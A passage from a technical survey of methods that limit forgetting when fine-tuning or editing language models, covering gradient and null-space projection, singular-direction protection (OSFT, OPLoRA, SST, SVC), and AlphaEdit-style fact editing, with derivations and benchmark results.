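2. Remove their components in the protected subspace: $\hat H_t = H_t - MM^\top H_t$. As in GPM, the columns of $M$ span the old tasks' main input directions.
3. Apply SVD to $\hat H_t$ and make its top $r$ input directions the rows of $A_t$.
4. Train $B_t$, starting from zero.
5. Merge the adapter into the weights and add the new task's input directions to the protected subspace.

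The protected subspace comes from DualGPM, a version of GPM that stores either the protected directions or the free ones, whichever set is smaller.

In the three-weight example, removing the component of the new input $b=(1,0,1)$ along $a$ leaves $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,1)$, and $A_2$ is this vector scaled to length one. Its dot product with $a$ is zero, and its dot product with $b$ is about 1.22. To raise the output on $b$ from 1 to 3, training must set $B_2$ to about 1.63. The resulting weight change equals the projected step from the earlier example.

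This design also avoids the leakage that Adam causes when GPM projects only the gradient. However Adam and weight decay change $B_t$, $B_tA_tx$ stays at zero whenever $A_tx=0$. The remaining error comes from approximating the old inputs with a limited number of directions.

Liang and Li tested the design with a pretrained vision transformer on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic images in 200 classes. They compared four ways of choosing $A_t$. The table gives the final accuracy for each, with the classes split into 5, 10 or 20 tasks.

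| Directions in $A_t$ | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.5 | 67.4 | 56.2 |
| The new task's main directions | 67.0 | 57.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, but perpendicular to old inputs | 75.9 | 74.6 | 68.8 |
| The new task's main directions after removing old inputs (InfLoRA) | 77.5 | 75.7 | 71.0 |

On 20 tasks, choosing directions that avoid the old tasks' inputs raised accuracy by 12.6 points over random directions. Fitting the directions to the new task's inputs added another 2.2 points, but only after removing the old tasks' directions. Without that step, fitting to the new inputs was the worst choice, presumably because different image tasks share many of their strongest input directions. InfLoRA reached 71.0 percent, compared with 67.3 for the best competing method and 81.1 for joint training.

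### Twenty invented facts

O'Neill and colleagues tested whether reducing the overlap between adapters reduces forgetting. They taught Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion weights, 20 invented facts one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Each fact had 24 varied training examples and its own rank-16 adapter on two of the matrices in each attention layer. They penalised overlap between the $A$ matrices with $\lambda=0.005$, a value they chose in a trial on five other facts.

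After the last fact, the model answered questions that required applying one of the first 19 facts or combining it with other knowledge. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Method | Mean overlap | Accuracy on earlier facts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters, no penalty | 0.00760 | 44.4% |
| O-LoRA | 0.00288 | 46.7% |
| Each adapter merged before the next fact | – | 45.6% |

The penalty cut overlap by 62 percent, but the 2.3-point difference in accuracy over three runs is too small to count as a clear gain.

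The likely reason is that there was very little overlap to remove. For adapters $i$ and $j$, let the columns of $Q_i$ and $Q_j$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the rows of $A_i$ and $A_j$. The overlap is

$$o_{ij} = \frac{\|Q_i^\top Q_j\|_F^2}{r},$$

which is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a random $r$-dimensional subspace contains on average a fraction $r/d$ of any vector's squared length. Two random subspaces therefore have an expected overlap of $r/d$. The matrices that O'Neill and colleagues adapted take 2,560 inputs, so the random level is

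$$\frac{16}{2560} = 0.00625.$$

Without the penalty, the adapters overlapped only 1.2 times as much as random subspaces would. The penalty reduced the overlap to less than half the random level. The model also had enough space, since a layer this wide could hold 160 perpendicular adapters of rank 16.

Even when adapters barely overlap, old questions can still activate the new adapters. A random 16-dimensional subspace captures about 0.6 percent of an average input's squared length, whether the input is old or new. $B_t$ must amplify this small signal enough for the model to learn the new fact, and it amplifies the signal from an old question just as much. Consistent with this, random rows did much worse in Liang and Li's ablation than rows perpendicular to the old inputs, even though random subspaces in a wide layer hardly overlap.

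The errors in another experiment by O'Neill and colleagues also fit this explanation. They trained the model on each fact by repeating one sentence, merged each adapter, and looked at facts for which the model now failed every question. Of the wrong answers, 69 percent contained material from a later fact. Yet the original sentences had typically kept 69 percent of the log-probability they gained in training. Much of what the model had learned was still in the weights, but later facts were interfering with its answers.

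The choice of training data mattered far more than the penalty. With merged adapters, accuracy on earlier facts was 46 percent when every fact had varied examples and 1 percent when every fact had a single repeated sentence. Training on 20 facts with varied examples also lowered the model's score on 100 unrelated questions from 81 to 62 percent, so some of the forgetting may come from general damage to the model rather than conflict between particular facts. The experiment used a weak penalty and very narrow tasks, and a stronger penalty might help on broader tasks that overlap more.

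### Does orthogonality help only when tasks overlap?

Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, also found no clear benefit from O-LoRA. The test used a vision transformer with rank-8 adapters on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks. Over five runs, average forgetting was 12.9 percent with O-LoRA and 13.5 percent with ordinary LoRA. The $p$-value was 0.73, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur 73 percent of the time if the penalty had no effect.

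Steele argues that orthogonal methods help only when the tasks' gradient subspaces naturally overlap a lot, and that the subspaces in this study were already well separated. The first claim is plausible, but the study did not test O-LoRA on tasks with high overlap. The second is questionable because the closest directions of two subspaces were about 60 degrees apart on average, which is far from perpendicular ($\cos^2 60^\circ = 0.25$).

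The penalty also barely changed that angle, from 1.05 to 1.06 radians. O-LoRA therefore failed to separate the gradients of these tasks, and the experiment doesn't show whether separating them would have helped. Some of the remaining forgetting was preventable, since adding an EWC penalty to the adapters reduced it to 9.0 percent.

Steele also proposes a formula for forgetting in terms of the smallest angle $\theta$ between two tasks' gradient subspaces:

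$$F = \alpha\,(1-\cos^2\theta)+\beta.$$

The fitted $\alpha$ is 1.93, so forgetting rises as the subspaces move apart, the opposite of the assumption behind O-LoRA. Steele attributes this to more diverse tasks being harder to retain. The derivation doesn't support the formula. It starts from a term proportional to $\cos\theta$, which is largest when the subspaces coincide, but replaces it with $1-\cos^2\theta$, which is zero when they coincide. I would not use this formula to decide when to separate adapters.

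### Projecting gradients instead of penalising weights

The original O-LoRA experiments show that the penalty can help on some sequences of text tasks. Later methods have improved on those results, though not always by making the adapters more orthogonal.

In *Continual Gradient Low-Rank Projection Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that O-LoRA kept its adapter weights orthogonal, but the gradients of different tasks overlapped more as tasks accumulated. Their method, GORP, projects the gradients themselves, much like GPM. It takes the protected directions from Adam's running average of the gradient, so it doesn't need to collect activations as GPM does.

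On the T5-large benchmark, GORP reached 79.8 percent on four-task sequences and 76.0 percent on fifteen-task sequences, compared with 75.8 and 69.6 percent for O-LoRA. GORP also had better backward transfer (BWT), at −0.8 points versus −7.8 for O-LoRA on four tasks and −4.3 versus −16.4 on fifteen.

However, GORP also trains some full weight matrices alongside the adapters and compresses those matrices' gradients to low rank to save memory. In an ablation, projecting only the adapters' gradients improved accuracy by 0.7 points, while the complete method improved it by 3.9. The extra trainable weights probably account for much of the gain.

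### Multiplying the weights instead of adding to them

Cao and Wu (2025), in *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning*, changed the form of the update. Their method, OLieRA, multiplies each pretrained weight by its own factor:

$$W_0\odot\exp(BA)\approx W_0+W_0\odot(BA),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry and $\exp$ also applies to each entry. Matrices with no zero entries form a Lie group under this multiplication, meaning roughly that one can combine and undo such changes smoothly. Cao and Wu argue that this better preserves the structure of the pretrained weights.

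OLieRA scored 79.6 percent on the four-task benchmark and 72.6 percent on the fifteen-task one, 3.8 and 3.0 points above O-LoRA. With an ordinary additive update and the same penalty, it averaged 77.2 percent on four tasks, so well over half of the four-task gain came from the multiplicative update. Some of the rest may come from longer training, because OLieRA made two passes over each task and the original O-LoRA experiments made one.

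There is also little sign that OLieRA's updates interfere less with old tasks. Its penalty compares the factors $\exp(B_iA_i)$ of different tasks, but small updates make all their entries close to 1, so the factors are nearly parallel even when the updates are not. Cao and Wu measured how far the last update moved weights that mattered to the preceding task, and this measure was several times higher for OLieRA than for O-LoRA in all three task orders. They interpret this as useful sharing between tasks, which may be right, but it means the results are not evidence for orthogonality.

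### Switching new adapters off on old inputs

Liang and Li (2025), in *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Language Models*, return to the problem of old inputs activating new adapters. Their method, GainLoRA, gives each adapter a gate, a small network that reads the average of the prompt's token embeddings and outputs a number $g_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$h = W_0x+\sum_i g_i\,B_iA_ix.$$

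GainLoRA is designed so that the newest gate outputs zero on old prompts. It initializes the gate's final layer to be orthogonal to the activations that old prompts produce there, and uses a function that maps zero to zero. It then applies GPM to every update of the gate, so the output on old prompts should stay at zero throughout training. The token embeddings don't change, so the layer-by-layer argument for GPM applies from the gate's first layer onwards.

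Liang and Li added gates to both O-LoRA and InfLoRA and trained Llama-2-7B on 15 tasks, including summarisation, question answering and sentiment analysis. The table gives results for one task order. The score averages accuracy on classification tasks and word overlap with reference answers on the others. Unconstrained gates have neither the special starting point nor the projection.

| Method | Final score | Forgetting (points) |
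|---|---|---|
| O-LoRA | 39.4 | 15.8 |
| O-LoRA with unconstrained gates | 34.5 | 23.5 |
| O-LoRA with GainLoRA gates | 51.1 | 5.0 |
| InfLoRA | 42.9 | 11.2 |
| InfLoRA with unconstrained gates | 49.1 | 6.1 |
| InfLoRA with GainLoRA gates | 51.3 | 2.8 |

Unconstrained gates made forgetting worse with O-LoRA, so the benefit there came from keeping the gates closed on old prompts. InfLoRA improved even with unconstrained gates. On its own, InfLoRA had 11.2 points of forgetting, which shows how far its approximate protection can fall short on varied language tasks. On the larger Llama-2-13B, with the same task order, its forgetting was 14.9 points, slightly more than O-LoRA's 14.2.

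These are the clearest gains among the later methods, and they come from an orthogonality constraint on old inputs. The gate relies on old and new prompts having different average embeddings, so tasks with similar wording but different answers would be much harder to separate.

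## How the largest singular directions of pretrained weights are protected

GPM, InfLoRA and GainLoRA all need inputs from the old tasks, at least long enough to record the inputs' main directions. For a pretrained language model, the old task is pretraining, and people who fine-tune the model rarely have the pretraining data. Several methods therefore derive the protected subspace from the pretrained weights. Red Hat (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on eight new tasks, without this protection, cut one model's score on school maths problems from 29 to 2 percent.

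If a weight matrix has the SVD $W=\sum_i\sigma_i u_iv_i^\top$, the layer projects its input onto each $v_i$, multiplies the result by $\sigma_i$ and adds it to the output along $u_i$. The methods assume that the components with the largest singular values hold most of the model's knowledge, so they protect the top $k$ components and restrict training to the rest.

Let the columns of $U_k$ be the top $k$ output directions and the columns of $V_k$ the top $k$ input directions. The matrix $P_U=U_kU_k^\top$ keeps only the protected part of an output, and $Q_U=I-P_U$ keeps only the free part. $P_V$ and $Q_V$ do the same for inputs.

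### Orthogonal subspace fine-tuning

Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues (2025), in *Sculpting Subspaces*, introduced orthogonal subspace fine-tuning (OSFT), which trains the full weight matrices without adapters. For each new task, it works as follows:

1. Score each layer's importance $I$ by the average cosine similarity between its inputs $x$ and outputs $Wx$ on samples from the previous task. Rescale the scores so that they average 1.
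2. Apply SVD to each weight matrix and protect a fraction $r$ of its top singular directions, where
$$r = 0.1 + I\,(0.8-0.1).$$
3. At each training step, compute the gradient $G$ and replace it with
$$G' = G - P_U\,G\,P_V.$$

Layers whose outputs resemble their inputs score higher because they are thought to pass on features that later layers need, which makes changing them risky. The method protects 80 percent of the directions in a layer of average importance and 45 percent in a layer with half that importance. The 80 percent is the average across layers, because the scores average 1, although Nayak and colleagues describe it as an upper limit. A layer with a score of 1.29 or more would have no directions left to train.

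The importance score also reintroduces the data problem, because the "previous task" for the first round of fine-tuning is pretraining. Practical versions are simpler. A commit note on SemanticDiff describes an implementation for Hugging Face's fine-tuning library that omits the score, and Red Hat's own tool, as documented on PyPI, has a single setting for the share of directions to leave trainable.

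On the 15 text tasks used to test O-LoRA, OSFT reached 71.3 percent average accuracy with T5-large, 1.7 points above O-LoRA. On the shorter sequence, the two scored about the same. OSFT's lead was larger on TRACE, a sequence of eight varied tasks that include code, arithmetic, and Chinese and German text. With a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model, it averaged 48.4 percent, compared with 41.3 for O-LoRA. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 46.6 to 47.7 percent, but its score on school maths problems fell from 26.1 to 7.7 percent despite the protection.

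### What each projection still permits

Xiong and Xie (2026), in *OPLoRA*, apply a stricter projection to a LoRA adapter:

$$\Delta W = Q_U\,BA\,Q_V.$$

Since $Q_Vv_i=0$ for every protected $v_i$, the update has no effect on an input along $v_i$, and

$$(W+\Delta W)\,v_i = Wv_i = \sigma_iu_i.$$

The same argument on the output side gives $(W+\Delta W)^\top u_i=\sigma_iv_i$, so each protected triple $(u_i,\sigma_i,v_i)$ remains an exact singular triple of the new matrix for any $A$ and $B$.

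OSFT has no such guarantee. Chavan and colleagues point out that any update splits into four blocks, one for each combination of protected or free input directions with protected or free output directions.

| Reads from | Writes to | Block | OSFT | OPLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | Protected | $P_U\Delta W P_V$ | Removes | Removes |
| Free | Protected | $P_U\Delta W Q_V$ | Permits | Removes |
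| Protected | Free | $Q_U\Delta W P_V$ | Permits | Removes |
| Free | Free | $Q_U\Delta W Q_V$ | Permits | Permits |

Take a matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and protect the larger direction. From a proposed update with entries $a,b,c,d$, the two methods leave

$$\text{OSFT: }\begin{pmatrix}0&b\\c&d\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{OPLoRA: }\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&d\end{pmatrix}.$$

The protected input $(1,0)$ produced $(3,0)$ before the OSFT update and produces $(3,c)$ after it. GPM's projection, which acts only on the input side, would have removed both $a$ and $c$. Removing only the component that lies in both protected subspaces is thus weaker than removing everything that involves either one.

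If 80 percent of a square matrix's directions are protected, OSFT leaves $1-0.8^2$, or 36 percent, of the update's dimensions free, while the two-sided projection leaves $0.2^2$, or 4 percent. The 2026 version of *Sculpting Subspaces* describes OSFT's updates as "strictly orthogonal" to the preserved subspaces. Under the formula above, this is true only of the block protected on both sides. OSFT also projects the gradient before the AdamW optimiser rescales it, which causes further leakage.

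OPLoRA preserves the protected singular triples exactly, but they need not stay the largest, because training can raise another singular value above theirs. The layer's response to a real input can also change, because the input usually has some component along the free directions.

Xiong and Xie protected only 16 or 128 directions per matrix, and the gains over ordinary LoRA were often small. They trained LLaMA-2 7B on commonsense questions and tested it on maths, code and reading comprehension. Protecting 128 directions improved on LoRA by less than one point on each test, and protecting 16 gave the same scores as LoRA. The largest gain came after training on maths, when accuracy on easy science questions was 67.3 percent, compared with 62.2 for LoRA. They don't report the model's scores before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much forgetting there was to prevent.

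### Do large singular values mark important knowledge?

Nayak and colleagues give a theoretical argument based on curvature. If training on the old task has converged, a weight change $\Delta\theta$ raises the old loss by about $\tfrac12\Delta\theta^\top H\Delta\theta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. A change of a given size therefore does the most harm along the eigenvectors of $H$ with the largest eigenvalues. Computing these eigenvectors is impractical for a large model, so OSFT uses the top singular directions of the weights instead, based on a reported correlation between the two. The paper's proof that protection reduces forgetting applies to the eigenvectors, not to the singular directions that OSFT protects.

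They also removed small singular components from an eight-billion-parameter Granite model, one matrix at a time. Removing 99 percent of the components from one feedforward matrix did not lower the model's benchmark score. But removing just the smallest 10 percent from attention key matrices lowered the score in nine tests and raised it in three. A statistical test meant to separate signal from noise classed none of the model's singular values as noise, though trained weights violate the test's assumptions.

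Even if pruning the small singular directions barely affected performance, that would not show that training in them is safe. Suppose a layer has singular values 10 and 0.1, and an old input is $(1,1)$ in the layer's input directions. The output is $(10,\,0.1)$, and deleting the small component changes it only slightly, to $(10,\,0)$. But the small singular value was suppressing the input's second component. If training raised that value to 5, which OSFT and OPLoRA both permit, the output would become $(10,\,5)$.

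Protection therefore depends on old inputs having only small components along the free directions. Nayak and colleagues checked this for one matrix with data from one earlier task. The inputs' components along the top three directions were 55.5, 18.1 and 1.8, and they kept shrinking along later directions. This is the right kind of evidence for the premise, but it comes from the same layer that had tolerated 99 percent pruning, so the result may be unusually favourable.

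Two LoRA variants allow a more direct comparison, since PiSSA starts its adapters from the largest singular components and MiLoRA from the smallest. In *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained four models with each variant on the TRACE tasks in three orders. MiLoRA kept more school maths ability than PiSSA in 10 of the 12 cases, but more coding ability in only 7. When they put adapters on every linear layer of Llama3-8B instead of just two attention matrices, the gap in maths widened, with MiLoRA at 41.6 percent and PiSSA at 3.6 percent. These results favour the premise on average, but the test is rough because an adapter's starting point doesn't confine its later training.

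Evidence also suggests that useful content extends far down the spectrum. When Nayak and colleagues halved both ratios in OSFT's formula, so that it protected about 40 percent of directions instead of 80, average accuracy on a sequence of text tasks fell from 79.6 to 51.5 percent. That drop would be hard to explain if only the top few directions held knowledge. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Orthogonal Fine-Tuning with Principal Subspace Adaptation*, even adapt the model inside the principal subspace, though they allow only orthogonal transformations there.

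### Protecting 99 percent of the directions

Two papers from October 2026 test this approach against stricter or more selective rules. In one of them, Chavan and colleagues introduced Subspace Tuning (SST), which applies the two-sided projection to the optimiser's finished update:

$$\Delta W \leftarrow Q_U\,\Delta W\,Q_V.$$

Unlike OPLoRA, SST has no adapter and protects 99 percent of each matrix's singular directions. In a square matrix of width 4,096, this leaves 41 free directions on each side, so an update has only $41\times41=1{,}681$ free numbers, far fewer than the 65,536 in a rank-8 adapter. Updates to rectangular matrices have more free numbers. In a matrix with 12,288 outputs and 4,096 inputs, SST still protects only 4,055 output directions, which leaves about 338,000 free numbers.

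Chavan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B separately on science, finance, pathology and medicine, using worked solutions with reasoning. They then measured prior ability as the average score on five tests of scientific knowledge, general knowledge, maths, coding and instruction following. The table gives averages over the four domains, in percent.

| Method | New domain | Prior ability |
|---|---|---|
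| Before fine-tuning | 71.0 | 81.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.8 | 37.6 |
| OSFT | 77.9 | 54.9 |
| OPLoRA | 74.7 | 63.1 |
| SST | 75.7 | 79.6 |

SST lost 1.4 points of prior ability, compared with 26.1 for OSFT and 17.9 for OPLoRA, and learned the new domains about as well as ordinary fine-tuning. OSFT learned them slightly better, as expected from its looser constraint.

Much of SST's lead over OPLoRA comes from protecting more directions. When OPLoRA protected 99 percent of directions, it averaged about 73 percent on prior ability, which closed about 60 percent of the gap. The rest may come from projecting the finished update or from training without a low-rank adapter.

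It is less clear how much of the benefit depends on freeing the *smallest* directions. Protecting more of the spectrum steadily improved retention, but Chavan and colleagues did not try freeing a random 1 percent of directions. Some of the benefit could come from restricting updates to so few directions, whichever ones they are.

The result also depends on the model. After five passes over the science data with SST, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters lost 8.0 points of prior ability, but the 8-billion and 14-billion models lost only 0.9. SST was less effective on the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where it halved the loss of prior ability after training on tool use, from 11.3 to 5.6 points, but gave no benefit after training on science. For the science task, Chavan and colleagues had to reduce the protected share from 99 to 90 percent because the model couldn't learn in the remaining 1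 percent.

### Refreshing the protected subspace

SST can recompute the SVD during training and protect the top directions of the *current* weights. This frees new directions when the original ones become too restrictive.

Suppose a matrix has singular values 10, 5 and 1, and SST protects the top two components. Training can change only the third component, and it raises that singular value to 6. The component with value 5 now ranks third, so at the next refresh SST protects the components with values 10 and 6 instead. This protects the new learning but lets further training change a pretrained component that SST had protected.

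| Refresh | New domain | Prior ability |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 75.7 | 79.6 |
| Every 100 steps | 76.7 | 79.2 |
| Every 10 steps | 79.5 | 74.9 |

Refreshing every 100 steps barely reduced retention. Refreshing every 10 steps raised scores on the new domains by 3.8 points but lowered prior ability by 4.7 points. This loss varied by domain, and prior ability ended 0.8 points below the original model after training on science but 9.8 points below it after training on medicine. Refreshing every 10 steps also makes training take about 38 percent longer, or 5 percent if eight processors share the SVD work.

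### Choosing directions by their effect on general text

Wang, Zhang and colleagues reject the fixed rule that small singular values are free and large ones are not. Their method, SVC, gives each pair $(u_i,v_i)$ two scores before training. The benefit score estimates how much changing the pair would lower the new task's loss. The cost score estimates how much the same change, $\Delta W_i$, would disturb the layer's outputs on general text:

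$$C_i = \text{average of } \|\Delta W_i\,x\|^2 \text{ over inputs } x \text{ from general text}.$$

The inputs come from 30,000 samples of web text and Python code, which stand in for the missing pretraining data. SVC discards pairs with a high cost score, then discards any pair if another has both a higher benefit and a lower cost. From the rest, it keeps the pairs with the highest ratio of benefit to cost. It trains these pairs and all the singular values.

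All else being equal, the benefit score grows with $\sigma_i^2$ and the cost score with $\sigma_i^4$, so the ratio of benefit to cost is higher for directions with small singular values. But such a direction can still have a high cost score if general text strongly activates it.

The table shows accuracy on school maths problems after training on all eight TRACE tasks in one order.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | OSFT | LoRA | SVC |
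|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 2.9 | 2.0 | 44.2 | 51.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.1 | 2.4 | 29.1 | 36.5 |
| Gemma2-9B | 5.4 | 3.4 | 73.1 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11.1 | 5.3 | 71.2 | 72.3 |

Ordinary LoRA came close to SVC on two of the models but was less reliable. With the tasks in a different order, Gemma2 scored 3.9 percent with LoRA and 74.9 percent with SVC.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, OSFT did no better than unprotected training, whereas Chavan and colleagues found that it clearly helped. The settings may partly explain Wang and colleagues' result. They made five passes over each task, whereas Nayak and colleagues made one, and they computed the importance scores on general text. They did not test OPLoRA.

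The most useful experiment for testing the premise kept the number of trainable pairs fixed and varied only which ones were trainable. On Llama3-8B, maths accuracy was 2.7 percent after training high-cost pairs, 44.1 percent after training medium-cost pairs and 51.4 percent after training low-cost pairs. So the choice of directions matters a great deal, not just their number. The low-cost group also averaged 51.1 percent on the new tasks, slightly above the full method's 49.6 percent, which suggests that the benefit score and the elaborate selection procedure add little.

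### Protection without a target

OSFT, OPLoRA and SST protect the directions with the largest singular values. They can't target a particular behaviour, because the SVD of a weight matrix doesn't show which behaviours use which directions. They therefore give little protection to a behaviour that relies on directions with small singular values, and they protect mistaken beliefs that rely on the largest ones as much as correct beliefs that do.

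The results are therefore uneven across abilities. OSFT preserved LLaMA-2's general knowledge but not its ability to do school maths. Qwen3-8B, trained on finance using SST with a refresh every 10 steps, kept its ability to follow instructions, but its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 60.1 to 40.4 percent.

SVC could in principle be aimed at protecting a specific behaviour by computing its cost score on examples of that behaviour instead of general text. Wang and colleagues did not try this, and it would require such examples, which deriving the subspace from the weights was meant to make unnecessary.

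## How null-space editing changes facts in language models

Knowledge editing changes individual facts in a language model, usually by solving for a small change to a few weight matrices rather than training on a new task. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) confines that change to the null space of old inputs, much as Adam-NSCL does when it trains image classifiers. It therefore needs a sample of old inputs, unlike methods based on the pretrained weights.

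### A feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values

Each block of a language model contains a feed-forward layer with two weight matrices. The first matrix and a nonlinear function turn the incoming activation into a long key vector $k$. The second matrix $W$ maps the key to a value vector $v = Wk$. Editing methods treat the layer as a lookup table. For the fact "Lower Assam is located in India", the key encodes the subject and the relation, and the value encodes the answer, India.

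One of the edits that Fang and colleagues show makes the model believe that Lower Assam is in Romania. It takes four steps:

1. Find the layers that matter for recalling facts. This involves adding noise to the model's activations, restoring them bit by bit, and seeing which restorations bring back the right answer. In Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion weights, Fang and colleagues edit layers 4 to 8.
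2. Run the prompt through the model and record the key $k$ at the subject, "Lower Assam".
3. Keep the weights fixed and use gradient descent to find a new value $v^*$ that makes the model likely to answer "Romania".
4. Change $W$ so that it maps $k$ to $v^*$.

The last step is a least-squares problem. Let the columns of $K_1$ and $V_1$ be the keys and new values for a batch of edits, and let $K_0$ and $V_0 = WK_0$ hold the keys and values to preserve. MEMIT, the editor that AlphaEdit builds on, looks for the change $\Delta$ that minimises

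$$\|(W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|(W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|^2.$$

With $R = V_1 - WK_1$ as the error that the edit must remove, the solution is

$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\,(K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}.$$

For a single new key, the size of this update along each eigenvector of $K_0K_0^\top$ is proportional to the key's component along that eigenvector divided by the eigenvalue. MEMIT therefore already favors directions in which old keys have small components. But its update can still include the other directions, so it balances accuracy on the new fact against damage to old ones.

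### Deriving AlphaEdit

AlphaEdit replaces this trade-off with a hard constraint. Nobody has a complete list of what a model knows, so Fang and colleagues estimate $K_0$ from 100,000 facts drawn at random from Wikipedia. In Llama 3 8B each key has 14,336 entries, so $K_0$ is too large to handle easily. As in Adam-NSCL, they use the covariance instead, here $K_0K_0^\top$, which has the same null space.

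They compute the eigenvectors of the covariance, keep those with eigenvalues below 0.01 as the columns of $\hat U$, and set $P = \hat U\hat U^\top$. If those eigenvalues were exactly zero, $PK_0$ would be zero too, and any change of the form $\Delta P$ would leave the old values untouched. The preservation term would then have no work to do, so AlphaEdit drops it. It adds a penalty on the size of the change and another that protects the keys of earlier edits, $K_p$:

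$$\min_\Delta\ \|(W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta PK_p\|^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the update that AlphaEdit adds to $W$:

$$\Delta P = RK_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}.$$

For one key $k$, one error $r$ and no earlier edits, this simplifies to

$$\Delta P = \frac{r\,(Pk)^\top}{1 + k^\top Pk}.$$

In the three-weight example, the old key is $a=(1,1,0)$, and the edit should raise the output on $b=(1,0,1)$ from 1 to 3. Since $Pb=(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,1)$ and $b^\top Pb=\tfrac32$, the update is $(0.4,-0.4,0.8)$. The output on $a$ stays at 2, and the output on $b$ rises to 2.2. It falls short of 3 because of the penalty on the size of the update. The shortfall shrinks as $Pb$, the free part of the key, gets longer.

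### Two thousand edits on Llama 3

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits in batches of 100 and tested the model after the last batch. The edits came from CounterFact, a dataset of false facts like the one about Lower Assam. For each edited fact and its paraphrases, the score is the percentage of prompts on which the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the original. For neighbouring facts, which are about different but related subjects, the score is the percentage of prompts on which the correct answer is still more probable than the new answer from the edit.

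| Method | Edited facts | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| RECT (MEMIT-style edits with restricted updates) | 66.1 | 63.6 | 61.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.3 | 67.8 | 46.6 |

AlphaEdit's lead on edited facts is unusually large here because MEMIT did so badly on this model. On the older GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.6 percent and AlphaEdit 99.8 percent. AlphaEdit also kept the text fluent. In one case study, a model edited with MEMIT answered a prompt about travelling to Lower Assam by repeating "Romania", while the model edited with AlphaEdit gave directions through Bucharest. The AlphaEdit model also maintained its scores on six general language tests through 3,000 edits.

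The drop in the score on neighbouring facts, from 89.5 to 67.9, is larger than it looks. The score compares only two answers, so a model with no relevant knowledge would get about 50 percent, and the drop covers more than half the distance to that level.

### Why the guarantee leaves out neighbouring facts

The null-space guarantee covers keys in the Wikipedia sample and combinations of them. For any other key $x$, a single edit changes the layer's output by

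$$\Delta P\,x = r\,\frac{k^\top Px}{1+k^\top Pk}.$$

The change depends on the overlap between $x$ and the edited key $k$ within the free subspace. A prompt about the country of another Indian region has the same relation as the Lower Assam prompt and a similar subject, so their keys probably overlap in that subspace. In the three-weight example, the key $(1,0.5,1)$ is close to $b$, and the edit raises its output from 1.5 to 2.5. This change is almost as large as the one on $b$, although the output on $a$ stays the same.

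Removing this overlap altogether would stop an edit from carrying over to paraphrases. The editor would instead have to distinguish "Lower Assam" in different wordings from other places in the same wording, and the projection contains no information about that difference.

Results on a second dataset, ZsRE, fit this explanation. The ZsRE test for side effects measures accuracy on unrelated questions, which was 31.9 percent before editing and 32.6 percent after 2,000 edits.

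### The sample decides what survives

Keys from other kinds of text may also lie partly in the free subspace. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Moir* that this makes Wikipedia a poor sample. Its articles seldom use the directions a model needs for code or mathematics, so the editor treats those directions as free.

OLMo-2, a model whose pretraining data is public, solved 77.3 percent of a set of school maths problems before editing. After 2,000 edits with MEMIT, it solved 35.2 percent with a covariance computed from Wikipedia and 48.5 percent with one computed from its actual pretraining mixture, which is 95 percent web text.

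For most models that mixture is secret, and later training changes the activations anyway. Moir therefore has the model itself generate 100,000 short texts, each starting from one random token, and computes the covariance from those. When generation began instead from only the start-of-text marker, more than half the samples opened with the marker for an assistant's reply, and many were stock maths solutions or refusals.

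The effect was largest for AlphaEdit on Qwen3-8B. The table gives percentages.

| Edits | Source of the sample | Edit accuracy | Neighbouring facts | School maths | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 88.2 | 73.0 |
| 5,000, one at a time | Wikipedia | 81.4 | 57.3 | 0.2 | 40.2 |
| 5,000, one at a time | The model's own text | 85.3 | 36.9 | 56.5 | 60.9 |
| 10,000 in one batch | Wikipedia | 62.0 | 59.1 | 2.6 | 48.9 |
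| 10,000 in one batch | The model's own text | 47.4 | 61.9 | 75.9 | 66.1 |

After 20,000 edits in one batch, maths accuracy was 79.9 percent with the model's own text and 10.9 percent with Wikipedia. The test with 5,000 separate edits is better evidence, because with Moir the model learned slightly more of the new facts and still kept far more of its maths accuracy. In the 10,000-edit batch, Moir made fewer successful edits, so some of its advantage there may come from changing the model less.

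In the sequential test, accuracy on neighbouring facts was 20 points lower when the sample was the model's own text rather than Wikipedia, presumably because Wikipedia covers encyclopaedic facts more densely.

Llama 3.1 and OLMo-2 were less sensitive. With AlphaEdit, both kept most of their maths ability whichever sample Kwon and colleagues used. After 20,000 batch edits, Llama 3.1 scored about 72 percent with either sample, down from 77.8 percent before editing. A Wikipedia covariance that looks safe on one model can therefore ruin another, and tests limited to factual questions would miss much of the damage.

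### LOKI and the null space of the weights

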